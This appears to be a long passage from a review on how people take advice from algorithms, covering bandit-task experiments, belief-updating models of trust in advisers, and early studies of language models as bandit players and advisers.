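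The 39% is only 12 players and the 16% only 5. Each player's "best adviser" also depends on a handful of thirty-pull games, which are short enough for luck to have a large effect. On a machine that gave 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points equally often, chance alone would typically move a thirty-pull total by nearly 8 points, more than the average gap between the UCB and horizon-aware teams. As Pandya and colleagues note, the steady explorers' average regret was about the same with either adviser, because those who did better with the horizon-aware one did better by a wider margin. The study makes a good case for delayed influence, but it needed a larger test to support matching advisers to players.

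### Steady advice and restless advice

Bao and colleagues ran that larger test. They analysed data from 587 people, recruited online in Britain, who opened boxes for points in games of 70 rounds with ten boxes to choose from. Each box's average payoff came from a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and single payoffs varied around that average with the same standard deviation. Everyone first played three games alone. Then 145 people played three more without help, while the other 442 played three in which a yellow square marked the box that an algorithm recommended. Everyone got new boxes for each game and earned a bonus that depended on their points.

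The three advisers used the scoring rule above and differed only in the bonus weight, which was 0.4 for the exploitative adviser, 1.4 for the balanced one and 3.3 for the explorative one. Bao and colleagues chose these values using 10,000 simulated games, in which the exploitative and explorative algorithms each averaged about 61 points per round and the balanced one about 62. The advisers therefore differed in style but performed almost equally well.

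The table gives averages per game. A "box change" is a round in which the player opens a different box from the round before. Bao and colleagues call these "switches", but the term does not mean switching to the adviser's answer.

| Group | Box changes, alone → second half | Points per round, alone → second half | Rounds matching the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 32.0 → 22.3 | 57.5 → 58.9 | – |
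| Exploitative (0.4) | 33.1 → 14.6 | 57.4 → 60.4 | 57.2 |
| Balanced (1.4) | 29.7 → 16.7 | 58.1 → 60.8 | 54.2 |
| Explorative (3.3) | 34.3 → 26.0 | 57.2 → 60.0 | 35.0 |

The figures in the last column are counts of matches out of 70 rounds, although Bao and colleagues call them a "number" in a table and a "percentage" in a chart caption. They can't be percentages, because regressions on the same variable predict a baseline of 173 matches for a player in the exploitative group who explores as much as her adviser recommends. The regressions must use totals over three games, or 210 rounds, since 173 divided by three is 58, close to the 57.2 in the table. People therefore matched the exploitative adviser in 82% of rounds, the balanced one in 77% and the explorative one in 50%.

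In the second half, the exploitative group earned 1.6 points per round more than the group without advice, and the balanced group earned 2.0 more. Both differences were significant. The explorative group earned 1.1 more, which narrowly missed significance (p = .074). Relative to its own starting point, though, the explorative group gained 2.8 points, as much as the balanced group and twice what the group without advice gained from practice. The explorative adviser probably helped too, even though people matched it in only half of the rounds, which is a reason not to judge the value of advice by the match rate.

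Bao and colleagues had also expected people to be more willing to take advice from an algorithm that explored about as much as they did, but they found no sign of this. People followed advice most when the algorithm explored less than they did. Those who had explored most on their own also gained most from advice, perhaps partly because they had scored worse to begin with and had more room to improve.

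### Does steady advice look like competent advice?

The exploitative adviser usually recommends the same box from round to round. Bao and colleagues suggest that people may see this consistency as a sign of expertise and the explorative adviser's switching between boxes as a sign of randomness. They present this only as a possibility, both in the 2022 working paper and in the journal version, published in December 2025.

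Players could match the algorithm's recommendations about as often without relying on them. By the middle of a game, most people have a favourite box and keep opening it, and a steady adviser recommends that box too. Suppose a player has opened one box fifty times and puts its average at 62. The exploitative algorithm, which learns from the payoffs she has collected, scores that box at 62.6 and a box she has never opened at 54. It will keep recommending her favourite, and she will match it every time, whether or not she looks at the yellow square.

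The explorative algorithm scores her favourite at 66.6 and the unopened box at 83. It recommends the unopened box until she opens it. Even an average box must be opened about three times before its score drops to the level of her favourite. If she ignores the advice for twenty rounds, it looks like bad advice the whole time.

So the player's own choices partly cause the switching she sees in the recommendations. Bao and colleagues showed this by computing what each algorithm would have recommended had the player always followed it. The actual recommendations usually looked more explorative than these, and the difference was largest for players who explored less than their adviser. This weakens one argument for the competence reading. When Bao and colleagues added the steadiness of the recommendations to a regression on matches, the share of variation explained rose from 55% to 81%. But people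 who ignore advice make it less steady, so causation can run in either direction.

Players without an adviser also changed boxes less often in the second half, going from 32 changes to 22, but players with the exploitative adviser went down to about 15. Advisers were assigned at random, so the difference shows that steady advice made players stick to a box more than they would have otherwise.

Bao and colleagues also tried to separate influence from agreement with a statistical model. In the first half, the model estimates from each person's choices how strictly she picks the box with the highest estimated value. The probability that she opens box $s$ is

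$$P(s) = \frac{e^{\beta q_s}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

where $q_s$ is the box's value as a Kalman filter would estimate it from her payoffs. A high $\beta$ means that she almost always takes the best-looking box, and a low one that she chooses more haphazardly. For the second half, the model keeps her $\beta$ fixed and adds $\rho$ points to the value of whichever box the adviser recommends. If both she and the adviser pick a box because it has paid well, the payoffs explain the match and $\rho$ stays small. If she picks a mediocre box because it has a yellow square around it, $\rho$ has to be large. For a player with a $\beta$ of 0.5, a $\rho$ of 3.5 makes the odds of choosing the recommended box nearly six times as high.

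The average $\rho$ was 3.6 points with the exploitative adviser, 2.2 with the balanced one and 2.0 with the explorative one. The competence reading predicts this order. But the model has no term for the habit of repeating the last choice, and it holds $\beta$ at its first-half value even though the unadvised group became steadier with practice. Both inflate $\rho$ for a steady adviser. When a person chooses the same box again out of habit and the adviser happens to name it, the model attributes the choice to the advice.

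The habit of repeating the last choice can be strong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, fitted a model with a repetition term to the choices of 31 people playing a different bandit game with payoffs on a similar scale. The players behaved as if the arm they had just chosen were worth about 5 points more than its record justified, which is larger than any of the average effects of advice that Bao and colleagues estimated.

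Their model comparison supports the same conclusion. For each group they compared the model containing $\rho$ with one that ignored the advice but re-estimated $\beta$ from the second half, and scored how well each predicted choices left out of the fitting. Including the advice improved the score by about 1,500 for the exploitative group, 4,400 for the balanced group and 8,800 for the explorative group. It improved predictions least in the group that matched the advice most, as one would expect if the steady adviser mainly named boxes that people were about to open anyway. In the explorative group, a recommendation was often a surprise, and some people acted on it.

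Steady advice changed behaviour, but much less than the 82% match rate suggests. The experiment also does not establish what people thought of the adviser's steadiness. Players rated the steadier advisers as more useful, but an adviser may well feel useful because it keeps endorsing the player's own choices. Running the exploitative algorithm over the second-half games of the 145 unadvised people would help measure the effect of the advice, by showing how often people matched advice they never saw. The working paper does not include this baseline.

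Either way, the practical concern remains. Explorative advice could have led people to try a wider range of options, but they ignored much of it, and the advice they did follow made them repeat their choices more.

### Advice on the outline or on the details

In *The Forest for the Trees*, Szőcs, Zhou and Wu (2025) varied the level of detail of the advice but kept its quality constant. Their 97 online players saw a row of eight squares, each in one of two colours, grouped in pairs inside four rectangles. A rectangle took one colour if its two squares matched and the other colour if they differed. Each square and each rectangle raised or lowered the payoff by an amount that the player had to discover. The arms were the 256 possible patterns. Because patterns share parts, players could learn about many of them by trying one, unlike in a plain bandit.

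One group of 52 got "global" advice, which specified the colours of all four rectangles and left the squares to the player. A group of 45 got "local" advice, which specified two rectangles completely, squares included, and left the other two open. Both kinds of advice narrow 256 patterns to 16, so they carry the same amount of information. To equalise quality as well, Szőcs and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of payoffs and kept 60 for which the two advisers' suggestions were about equally valuable after any number of random trials.

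People played three rounds alone, six with advice and three alone again. Each round had 20 choices and new payoffs. Scores rose by about 7.8 points when the advice began and fell by 5.3 when it ended. No group played all twelve rounds without advice, so some of the rise may have come from practice. The fall is stronger evidence that the advice helped, because practice would not lower scores. It suggests that most of the gain depended on having the advice on the screen, as also happens in longer games. The size of the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups.

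While receiving advice, the global group scored about 3 points higher than the local group. It had started about 4 points lower by chance. Szőcs and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but a group that starts behind tends to catch up somewhat without help, so the true advantage of global advice may be smaller.

People followed global and local advice equally often, so the advantage of global advice came from what they did within the 16 patterns that the advice left open. When people followed global advice, they beat the average value of those patterns by about 5 points more than people who followed local advice. A player who knows which pairs should match still has a manageable puzzle, and Szőcs and colleagues think this knowledge helps her organise what she learns.

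Szőcs and colleagues also simulated what the other adviser would have suggested for every choice. The unseen advice was as good as the real advice, which rules out one algorithm giving better advice as an explanation. People with global advice also matched the local advice they never saw more often than people with local advice matched the unseen global advice. The researchers took this as a sign that people with global advice worked it into their own reasoning. It could equally be a by-product of doing well, because the best pattern agreed with the best suggestion of both advisers, and anyone who gets close to that pattern will match good advice of any kind.

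### What if the adviser were a language model?

The advisers in these experiments so far have been formulas. Most people who ask a computer for advice today ask a language model, but as of late 2026 no published bandit experiment seems to have used one to advise a human player. The nearest recent experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, involved a single donation decision, with no payoffs to learn from. Researchers have let language models play bandits themselves, which gives some idea of the advice they would offer.

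In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, 100 times in a row, with 200 runs per condition. When both planets paid out 25% of the time, the models almost always started with X, and an early win or two kept many runs there. At the least random output setting, between 90% and 97% of runs made at least 80% of their visits to one planet. After a visit that paid nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9%. When one planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, this tendency to stay helped the models, which chose the better planet 95% to 98% of the time at the same setting.

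The instructions always mentioned X first, so the models may have preferred either the letter itself or whichever option came first in the prompt. Either way, a model used as an adviser would have no evidence behind its recommendation in the opening rounds. However, Wang and colleagues allowed the models only one character per answer, which left them no room to reason before choosing.

Zhang and colleagues compared people with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models in two games, with and without reasoning before each choice. In a ten-round game with two arms and fixed payoffs, reasoning brought some of the models up to the human level of directed exploration, which means deliberately trying options because little is known about them. In a 300-round game with four arms whose payoffs drifted, people had lower regret than all the models and the standard algorithms. Reasoning cut the models' regret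 substantially and brought the best of them close to the human level. But it did not lead them to seek out neglected arms, which players need to do because an arm that was poor earlier may have become the best.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this by separating two skills that a bandit task normally mixes, collecting evidence and interpreting it. Players can press four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the 90% button. The presses earn nothing, so the two skills can be measured separately. The 46 people who completed all their games succeeded 61% of the time, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. A perfect strategy would succeed 67.8% of the time. With extended reasoning, the models' losses from misinterpreting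 evidence fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, but losses from pressing uninformative buttons fell by only 3.0. Several models interpreted evidence at least as well as people did, but all of them chose their presses less well.

This suggests that such a model would be better at judging which of several uncertain options looks best so far than at advising someone which to try next. A user who has already tried several options can usually identify the leader without help, so the model would be strongest at the task where she needs the least help. Together with the results of Bao and colleagues, it also suggests a risk that nobody has yet tested in people. A model that settles early and sticks to its choice gives the kind of steady advice that people matched most, so its users might stop exploring sooner than they would have alone. Wang and colleagues propose testing this by pairing people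 with biased and randomised advisers. The existing tests all used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the size of the weakness may have changed.

A language model can also use an algorithm instead of relying on its own instincts. In a transcript in *When Greedy Wins* (2025), a small language model trained on bandits names the upper confidence bound rule, writes out the formula and starts scoring five arms with it. When the calculation is completed, the arm with the best average, which has been pulled ten times, narrowly wins with a score of 2.27, against 2.23 for an arm pulled only twice.

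A system can also divide the work between a bandit algorithm and a language model. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) compared such systems in a field study of messages meant to encourage healthier behaviour. Language models choosing on their own stressed the benefits of acting, one of four persuasive techniques, in 60 to 70% of their messages. A bandit algorithm spread its choices more evenly, whether or not a language model worked alongside it. Recipients found the combination's messages as helpful as those from the language models alone, despite the extra exploration. However, recipients only received messages and did not choose arms on a machine's recommendation.

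### What a bandit captures and what it leaves out

In a bandit task, the experimenter knows the true payoffs and can calculate the value of each piece of advice. She can also rerun the adviser, which is a formula, on games whose players never saw its advice. Pandya and colleagues needed such reruns to find a delayed effect, and Szőcs and colleagues needed them to rule out a difference in quality. Few researchers studying advice on medical images or loan applications could build three advisers that are almost equally good and differ only in how much they explore.

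Bandit tasks are less good at measuring deliberate exploration, though they seem designed for it. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* tested people on three different bandit tasks and found that they settled quickly on a favourite and explored so little that their estimated preference for uncertain options was negative. Bao and colleagues likewise found that their players differed mainly in how randomly they chose. An adviser that recommends exploring in such a game recommends something players rarely do on their own, so people may resist it less in settings where they enjoy looking around, such as shopping or choosing music.

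The tasks leave out other things by design. The player has no expertise or private information, since she and the adviser learn from the same payoffs, whereas a doctor or a buyer often knows something that the software doesn't. In the three experiments with human players, the advice was a highlighted option with no reason attached, so they can't show whether people would accept a detour if the adviser explained that it was one. Players see each payoff immediately, and opening a box doesn't change what the other boxes contain. The stakes are a few pounds or dollars. Each adviser also kept to one rule throughout, so players never had to notice a good adviser becoming a bad one.

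## Learning how good the adviser is

Someone who works with an adviser of unknown or changing quality has to use the same outcomes to learn both which option is best and how often the adviser is right. When a recommended card pays nothing, she must decide whether to blame the card, the adviser or bad luck.

### How a belief about an adviser moves

Most models of this learning start from one number, the person's belief $b$ that the next piece of advice will be right. After each outcome, the belief moves part of the way towards what happened:

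$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha\,(o - b)$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If a person starts at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.2, her belief rises to 0.6 after the adviser is right once and to 0.68 after it is right again. If the adviser is then wrong, her belief falls to 0.544, which undoes about three quarters of the gain from the two successes.

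The fall is large because beliefs change more when an outcome is further from what the person expected. At a belief of 0.9, an error lowers the belief by 0.18, while a success raises it by only 0.02. A person who expects a lot from an adviser will therefore lose confidence quickly when it errs, even if she has nothing against algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, and higher expectations of the algorithm could explain part of that difference.

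A fixed learning rate also makes people forget. At 0.2, an outcome from ten rounds ago carries about a tenth of the weight of the latest one. Someone sure that the adviser's accuracy never changes would do better to count. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a counting rule as their benchmark:

$$p(c,f) = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

The opening belief is $p_0$, the AI has been right $c$ times and wrong $f$ times, and $S$ is the number of observations the opening belief counts as. With $p_0$ at 0.5 and $S$ at 10, the same three outcomes give successive estimates of 0.545, 0.583 and 0.538. Each new outcome counts for less as the record grows, which suits a stable adviser but is risky with one that is getting worse.

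### From belief to choice

The person still has to weigh the adviser against what she knows herself. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, modelled this for a game in which players predicted whether a lottery would come up green or blue. A pie chart showed the player the true odds, and an adviser recommended a colour. The choice rule first mixes the two sources:

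$$m = \zeta\,b + (1-\zeta)\,c$$

where $c$ is now the chance that the pie chart gives to the recommended colour and $\zeta$ is the weight on the adviser. It then converts the mixture into a probability of following the advice:

$$P(\text{follow}) = \frac{m^{\beta}}{m^{\beta} + (1-m)^{\beta}}$$

As in the bandit model of Bao and colleagues, a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices.

Suppose the adviser recommends blue and the pie chart gives blue only a 35% chance. Let $\zeta$ be 0.4, close to the players' average of 0.39, and let $\beta$ be 5. While her belief in the adviser is 0.68, the mixture is 0.48 and she follows the advice 41% of the time. After the error lowers her belief to 0.544, the mixture is 0.43 and she follows it 19% of the time. If the pie chart instead gave blue a 65% chance, she would pick blue 90% of the time even after the error, mostly because of the pie chart.

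How much people rely on advice in such games depends heavily on how accurate the experimenter makes it. Chang (2025), in *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, had players choose between two cards whose odds occasionally switched, and fitted one learning rule for the cards and another for the adviser. In pilot tests, players relied almost exclusively on an adviser that was right 70% of the time, while lower rates put them off altogether. Chang settled on 60%. An experimenter who wants to see people mix advice with their own learning has to choose an accuracy within a narrow range, so the average reliance in such a study is a poor guide to reliance elsewhere.

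### Advisers who change sides

Diaconescu and colleagues designed their 2014 game to give the adviser reasons to change his behaviour. Sixteen pairs of young men sat across from each other for 192 rounds. The adviser got a private tip about the winning colour that was right 80% of the time, and then held up a blue or a green card. The player earned a bonus if he finished with more than 65 points, and a bigger one above 115. The adviser earned his biggest bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and a smaller one between 95 and 110. He therefore did best by helping at first, misleading the player once he had reached 35, and helping again if the player passed 50.

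Nine of the sixteen advisers did roughly this, and four helped throughout. The other three tried to confuse the player from the start, and only they won the biggest bonus.

No single learning rate suits a player in this position. Suppose his belief in the adviser is 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.4, one tip that an honest adviser gets wrong by chance lowers his belief to 0.54. With a rate of 0.1, it takes five wrong tips in a row to lower it to 0.53, and by then a dishonest adviser would already have harmed him.

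The hierarchical Gaussian filter, the model that Diaconescu and colleagues favour, deals with this by letting the learning rate vary. It has three levels. The bottom one is whether the current advice is right. The middle one is the adviser's present tendency to give right advice, which drifts from round to round. The top one is volatility, or how fast that tendency is drifting. If $v$ is the volatility, the variance of each round's drift is

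$$e^{\kappa v + \omega}$$

where $\omega$ sets a constant background rate of change and $\kappa$ sets how strongly volatility adds to it. Updates then take this form:

$$\text{change in belief} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{precision of the prediction}}{\text{precision of the current belief}} \times \text{prediction error}$$

When the adviser seems to be changing, the player becomes less sure that his estimate of how good the adviser is remains current, so the next surprise changes that estimate more. When the adviser seems steady, the player treats an occasional error as noise. The choice rule also depends on how volatile the adviser seems, so a player who thinks the adviser is unstable acts less consistently on his beliefs.

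Diaconescu and colleagues fitted twelve models to the players' choices. They estimated that the full model best described 78% of players, and the version with a fixed learning rate under 2%. At eight points in the game, the experimenters also asked players whether the adviser was helpful, misleading or neither. The full model's running estimate of the adviser matched their answers, but the fixed-rate model's estimate did not.

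This is decent evidence that people adjust how fast they learn about an adviser, but it comes from sixteen players who had been warned that the adviser had hidden incentives and that his intentions might change. The adjustment didn't help them much either. Players were right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for someone who always bet with the pie chart and 74% for someone who always followed the adviser.

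In a 2020 study the odds were hidden as well. Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020), in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, recruited 48 people who had to work out the colour odds from experience while an adviser made recommendations in short videos. The odds and the adviser's reliability each went through stable and volatile stretches, on separate schedules. Players followed the advice less often, and wagered fewer points, when its reliability kept changing. The best model weights each source by its share of the total precision:

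$$w_{\text{advice}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{advice}}}{\pi_{\text{advice}} + \pi_{\text{cards}}}$$

The model adds a personal bias for or against the adviser. If a player's prediction from the advice is three times as precise as her prediction from the cards, the advice gets three quarters of the weight. In simulations, players who ignored volatility earned 21.6 fewer points on average. But the real players rated the advice as 75% helpful in the stable stretches and 50% in the volatile ones, so part of the drop in reliance may be ordinary learning that the advice had got worse.

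### Separating the cards from the teacher

In the lottery games, the winning colour always shows whether the adviser was right. Judging the adviser is harder in the card game in *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking* (Pereg, Hertz and colleagues, 2024), because the only clue is whether the chosen card gave a reward. Each trial offered two of four cards, and a "virtual teacher" recommended one of them. The chosen card gave a reward of 1 or 0, with odds that drifted over time. The teacher's accuracy also drifted, and averaged 63%. The analysis included 140 of the 153 people who completed the game.

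The computer generated a recommendation on every trial but showed it on only 60% of them, chosen at random. The other trials show how often players agreed with the teacher without seeing its advice, a baseline that most designs lack. Players picked the teacher's card 66% of the time when they could see the recommendation and 48% when they could not, so the advice changed about a third of the choices that would otherwise have differed from the teacher's. With two cards to choose from, 48% is about what guessing would produce, so the players' own learning had hardly brought their choices into line with the teacher's. Pereg and colleagues acknowledge that advice might have less influence in an easier task.

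To find out why people followed the teacher, the team gave the recommended card a value with three parts:

$$V_{\text{advised}} = \omega\,Q_{\text{card}} + (1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{follow}} + \varphi$$

$Q_{\text{card}}$ is what the player has learned about that card, and $Q_{\text{follow}}$ is what she has learned about doing as the teacher recommends. Both move towards each reward by the rule at the start of this section, so when she follows the advice and wins, the win counts in favour of the card and of the teacher. The last term, $\varphi$, is a fixed bonus for the recommended card whatever the record. (Here $\omega$ is the weight on the player's own learning, and has nothing to do with the $\omega$ of the lottery model.)

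The estimates were about 0.7 for $\omega$ and 0.2 for $\varphi$. This is a large bonus for a teacher whose advice has not yet proved useful. If the two cards were otherwise equal, it would make up for the recommended card having a payoff chance about 29 percentage points lower (0.2 divided by 0.7).

The model with both the fixed bonus and the learning predicted choices best. On the team's scale of predictive accuracy, it did 701 points worse without the bonus, 514 worse without the learning about the teacher, and 4,147 worse without both. Either process alone can therefore account for most of what the other explains, so the case for including both rests partly on two patterns in the raw choices. Players already leaned towards the recommended card the first time a new teacher gave advice, before they had anything to learn from. A reward also made them more likely to repeat what they had just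 done with the teacher's advice, but only when they could see that advice.

### What carries over to AI

The advisers in the lottery games were people, live in 2014 and on video in 2020. Pereg's teachers had cartoon faces and no person behind them, and the players knew this. None of these advisers was an AI system of the kind people now consult, and both research groups have evidence that the kind of source matters. When Pereg and colleagues replaced the teacher with a lottery wheel, the effect of showing the advice shrank. In the 2014 study, each pair also played a version in which the adviser wore a blindfold and drew his recommendation from one of six decks. The weight players gave the advice fell from 0.39 to 0.28. Diaconescu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of intention behind the advice, but some of the decks were right only 20% of the time, which is also a good reason to give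 them less weight.

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), a study from Helsinki, makes the most direct comparison. It recruited 900 people and analysed data from 810. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and decided after each one whether to count on a success next. Everyone saw the same sequences, but one group read that they were an AI's stock-market predictions, another that they were a person's, and a third that they were rolls of dice. Switching from a mostly failing sequence to its mirror image raised the share who counted on a success by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice.

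Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human". In their results, AI differs clearly from dice but only slightly from people, and the slight difference is statistically significant in their regression but not in their simpler test. People probably learn about AI advisers in broadly the same way as they learn about human ones, adjusting their beliefs to the adviser's record about as strongly.

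The starting point is less likely to carry over. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with either a language model or another participant. The language models persuaded them 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%, and a good record increased the models' influence more. People also may not watch an AI for changes the way Diaconescu's players watched a man with a bonus at stake. An AI's accuracy can change because of a new version or an unfamiliar type of question, and nobody warns the user that its intentions may shift.

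### What the person gets to see

People need evidence to learn how good an adviser is, and Jones and colleagues varied how much of it they got. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model and answered those five again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation adopted a consistently helpful model's answer 67% of the time and a consistently wrong model's answer 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the helpful model and 48% for the wrong one.

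The questions were deliberately hard, with an average accuracy of 47% in a pretest, so participants had no yardstick of their own. Jones and colleagues point to earlier work with human advisers in which people did sometimes judge quality without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much worse than they were. Even with feedback, the learning was coarse. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the difference between a model that had been right half the time and one that had always been wrong was not significant. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* fits the same picture: *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) had an AI recommend "Over 21" or "Under 21", gave no feedback, and found no learning over the trials on average. (The letters stand for "data-generating process", meaning whatever lies behind the recommendations.)

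The 240 people in the data that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, by contrast, got full feedback, meaning that they saw on every trial whether the AI was correct, even if they had not used it. They did ten trials each of grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, they rated how likely the AI was to be right in future on a scale of 0 to 100, and 67.3% of these ratings were unchanged from the previous one.

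The counting rule suggests that people may have left their reports unchanged because the changes it called for were small, rather than out of stubbornness. Someone who starts at 70% with $S$ at 10 should go up to 72.7% after a success and down to 63.6% after an error. By the tenth trial, a success raises the estimate by only about a point and a half, and few people will move a slider for that. Reports did move more often after bigger surprises. Across all trials, reports moved about half as far as the rule prescribes, while those that moved at all went about 95% of the way. Biswas and colleagues do not call this near-perfect learning, because looking only at reports that moved leaves out people who learned too little to change theirs.

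Other designs fall between these extremes and show people only part of the evidence. *Metacognitive Bandits* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2021) treated asking an AI for help as one arm of a bandit and relying on oneself as the other. In each of 240 trials, participants judged whether most of a set of moving dots were going left or right. After each answer they could ask the AI, see its recommendation and revise. If they did not ask, they found out whether their own answer was right but did not see what the AI would have recommended.

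| Feedback design | What the person learns about advice she ignores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shows every time whether the advice was right | As much as if she had followed it | Biswas and colleagues; the lottery games |
| Shows the payoff of her own choice | Nothing directly | Pereg and colleagues |
| Shows the advice only on request | Nothing | Kumar and colleagues |
| Shows no outcomes | Nothing, and little about advice she follows | Jones and colleagues, no-feedback groups |

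### Distrust that keeps itself going

The AI in the dot experiment was right 81% of the time and the participants 69%, so asking for its advice would have made them more accurate. Yet they asked less as the session went on, and some stopped asking after only a few trials.

In the model of Kumar and colleagues, a sensible person can stop asking the AI after one wrong answer. On each trial she compares an optimistic estimate of her own accuracy, given how hard the trial looks, with an optimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy, minus 0.1 for the effort of asking. An optimistic estimate is the value she thinks the true accuracy has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Suppose her estimate for herself is 0.7 and she begins with no opinion of the AI. Her estimate for the AI is then 0.90, or 0.80 after the deduction, so she asks. The AI gets that first question wrong for about one person in five. If it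 does, her estimate for the AI falls to 0.68, or 0.58 after the deduction, and she stops asking as long as her estimate for herself stays at 0.7.

Once she stops asking, she no longer sees the AI's answers, so her estimate stays at 0.58 for as long as the trials look manageable. If she had kept seeing them, two right answers in a row would have brought the estimate back to 0.86, or 0.76 after the cost, and she would have started asking again. She may still ask again on a hard trial, or on a whim, which the model also allows for. The same problem arises in an ordinary bandit task, where a player who ignores the recommended box never finds out what it would have paid.

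With partial feedback, misplaced trust does not last in the same way, because someone who trusts a bad adviser keeps consulting it and seeing its errors. The mistakes that persist are therefore mostly underreliance. Misplaced trust persists too when people get no feedback, as Jones and colleagues found in their groups without it.

The dot experiment is consistent with this account but does not establish it. Kumar and colleagues checked only whether their model matched the general pattern of the data, and some participants may have stopped asking because they were bored or in a hurry. A second group that saw the AI's answer on every trial, whether or not they asked for it, would separate the two explanations. If people stopped asking out of distrust, that group should return to the AI.

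### Early errors and late ones

The models differ on whether it matters when an adviser makes its mistakes. In the first worked example, two right answers and then an error left the belief at 0.544. With the error first, the same rule gives 0.4, then 0.52, then 0.616, so a person with a fixed learning rate thinks less of an adviser whose error is recent. Under the counting rule, the order makes no difference. When people see the AI's answers only on request, early errors should do the most harm, because an error on the first question can lead a person to stop asking, while an error on the tenth is weighed against a longer record.

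Herold and colleagues provide the nearest test, because some of their sequences showed the same outcomes in reverse order. Suppose a record has six successes in eight outcomes. A person who learns at a rate of 0.2 should reach a belief of 0.78 if four of the successes come in a row at the end, and 0.65 if those four come at the start. Participants who thought they were looking at an AI's record barely distinguished between the two orders. If anything, they were slightly less inclined to expect a success after a late run of successes. They judged by the total number of successes, much as the counting rule predicts. But they saw all eight outcomes at once and had no decisions to make as the outcomes came in. Someone who experiences the errors one at a time has to rely on memory and may well react differently.

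Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 Korean adults who had experience investing in funds three rounds of advice from either an AI or a human expert. For two thirds of them, the advice in the second round lost money. Trust fell sharply after the loss but ended the third round higher than it had begun. It also rose among people who had seen no error, which suggests that people trusted the advice more as they got used to the exercise. The drop did not differ reliably between AI and human advisers.

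Some of the people who saw the error also got an explanation of what had gone wrong. Han and Ko report that this helped trust to recover, but the benefit seems to have been short-lived. On a seven-point scale, average trust rose from 4.50 in the first round to 4.75 in the third among people who got the explanation, and from 4.55 to 4.73 among those who did not. Any difference between the groups just after the error had therefore gone one round later. The decisions were also hypothetical and the outcome was a rating, so the study is better evidence of how people feel about an adviser than of how much they rely on one. The error always came in the second round, so the study cannot show whether an earlier or later error would have hurt trust more.

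### Choosing among advisers

People can also respond to a disappointing adviser by switching to another. At the end of the Helsinki experiment, participants learned how well they had done and then chose whether an AI or a person would supply one last sequence. Herold and colleagues had arranged the outcomes so that some people did well and others badly regardless of merit. Among those who had been judging AI sequences, 65% chose the AI again after doing well and 47% after doing badly. Strikingly, most of those who had been judging human sequences, and so had not yet tried the AI, switched to it either way (75% after doing well and 88% after doing badly). The effect of good or bad results did not differ between the two sources.

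In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people choose among three AI advisers after repeated exposure to all of them over eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Each adviser followed the same pattern throughout, based on a questionnaire about the participant's values. The first recommended the option that those values favoured, for reasons that fitted them. The second recommended the same option for reasons that did not fit. The third argued from the participant's values to the opposite option. When asked which adviser they wanted to ask, 40% of people chose the third, 31% the first and 29% the second.

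Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser who shares their values but shows them another side. That is possible, but the study based the "opposite" option on questionnaire answers rather than on what participants would actually have chosen, so some may have picked the third adviser because it agreed with them.

People also no longer had a clear favourite when asked which adviser they would use for new tasks, such as answering a hurtful message or screening job candidates. The share who wanted none of them rose with how much the AI would do, from 12% when it would only advise to 27% when it would draft a message for review and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The dilemmas had no right answers and participants never learned how anything turned out, so they were learning about an adviser's character rather than its accuracy.

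Participants also saw all three replies to every dilemma side by side, whereas a person who has settled on one AI does not see what the others would have recommended. Her first choice of adviser could therefore last for the same reason that early distrust does.

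## Games in which each choice changes the next

In a sequential game, a move affects both the player's current payoff and what she can do afterwards, so a mistake may look like a good move until several turns later. A bad choice in a bandit task lowers only that turn's payoff, and the machines are the same on the next turn.

Suppose a driver reaches a charging station with an empty battery. She has two stretches of road ahead, each using 20% of the battery, with another station between them. Every stop takes 30 minutes plus the charging time, which grows faster than the amount of charge. In this invented example, charging 20% takes 8 minutes and charging 40% takes 32. If she charges 40%, she makes one stop of 62 minutes. If she charges 20%, she is back on the road after 38 minutes, but she has to stop again and spends 76 minutes in all. Charging for both stretches at once isn't always faster,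 though. If each stretch used 40% of the battery, and charging 80% took 128 minutes, two stops would take 124 minutes and a single stop 158. The better choice depends on the road ahead, so she has to learn a strategy, meaning a rule that gives a move for every situation she may meet.

### Scoring every move

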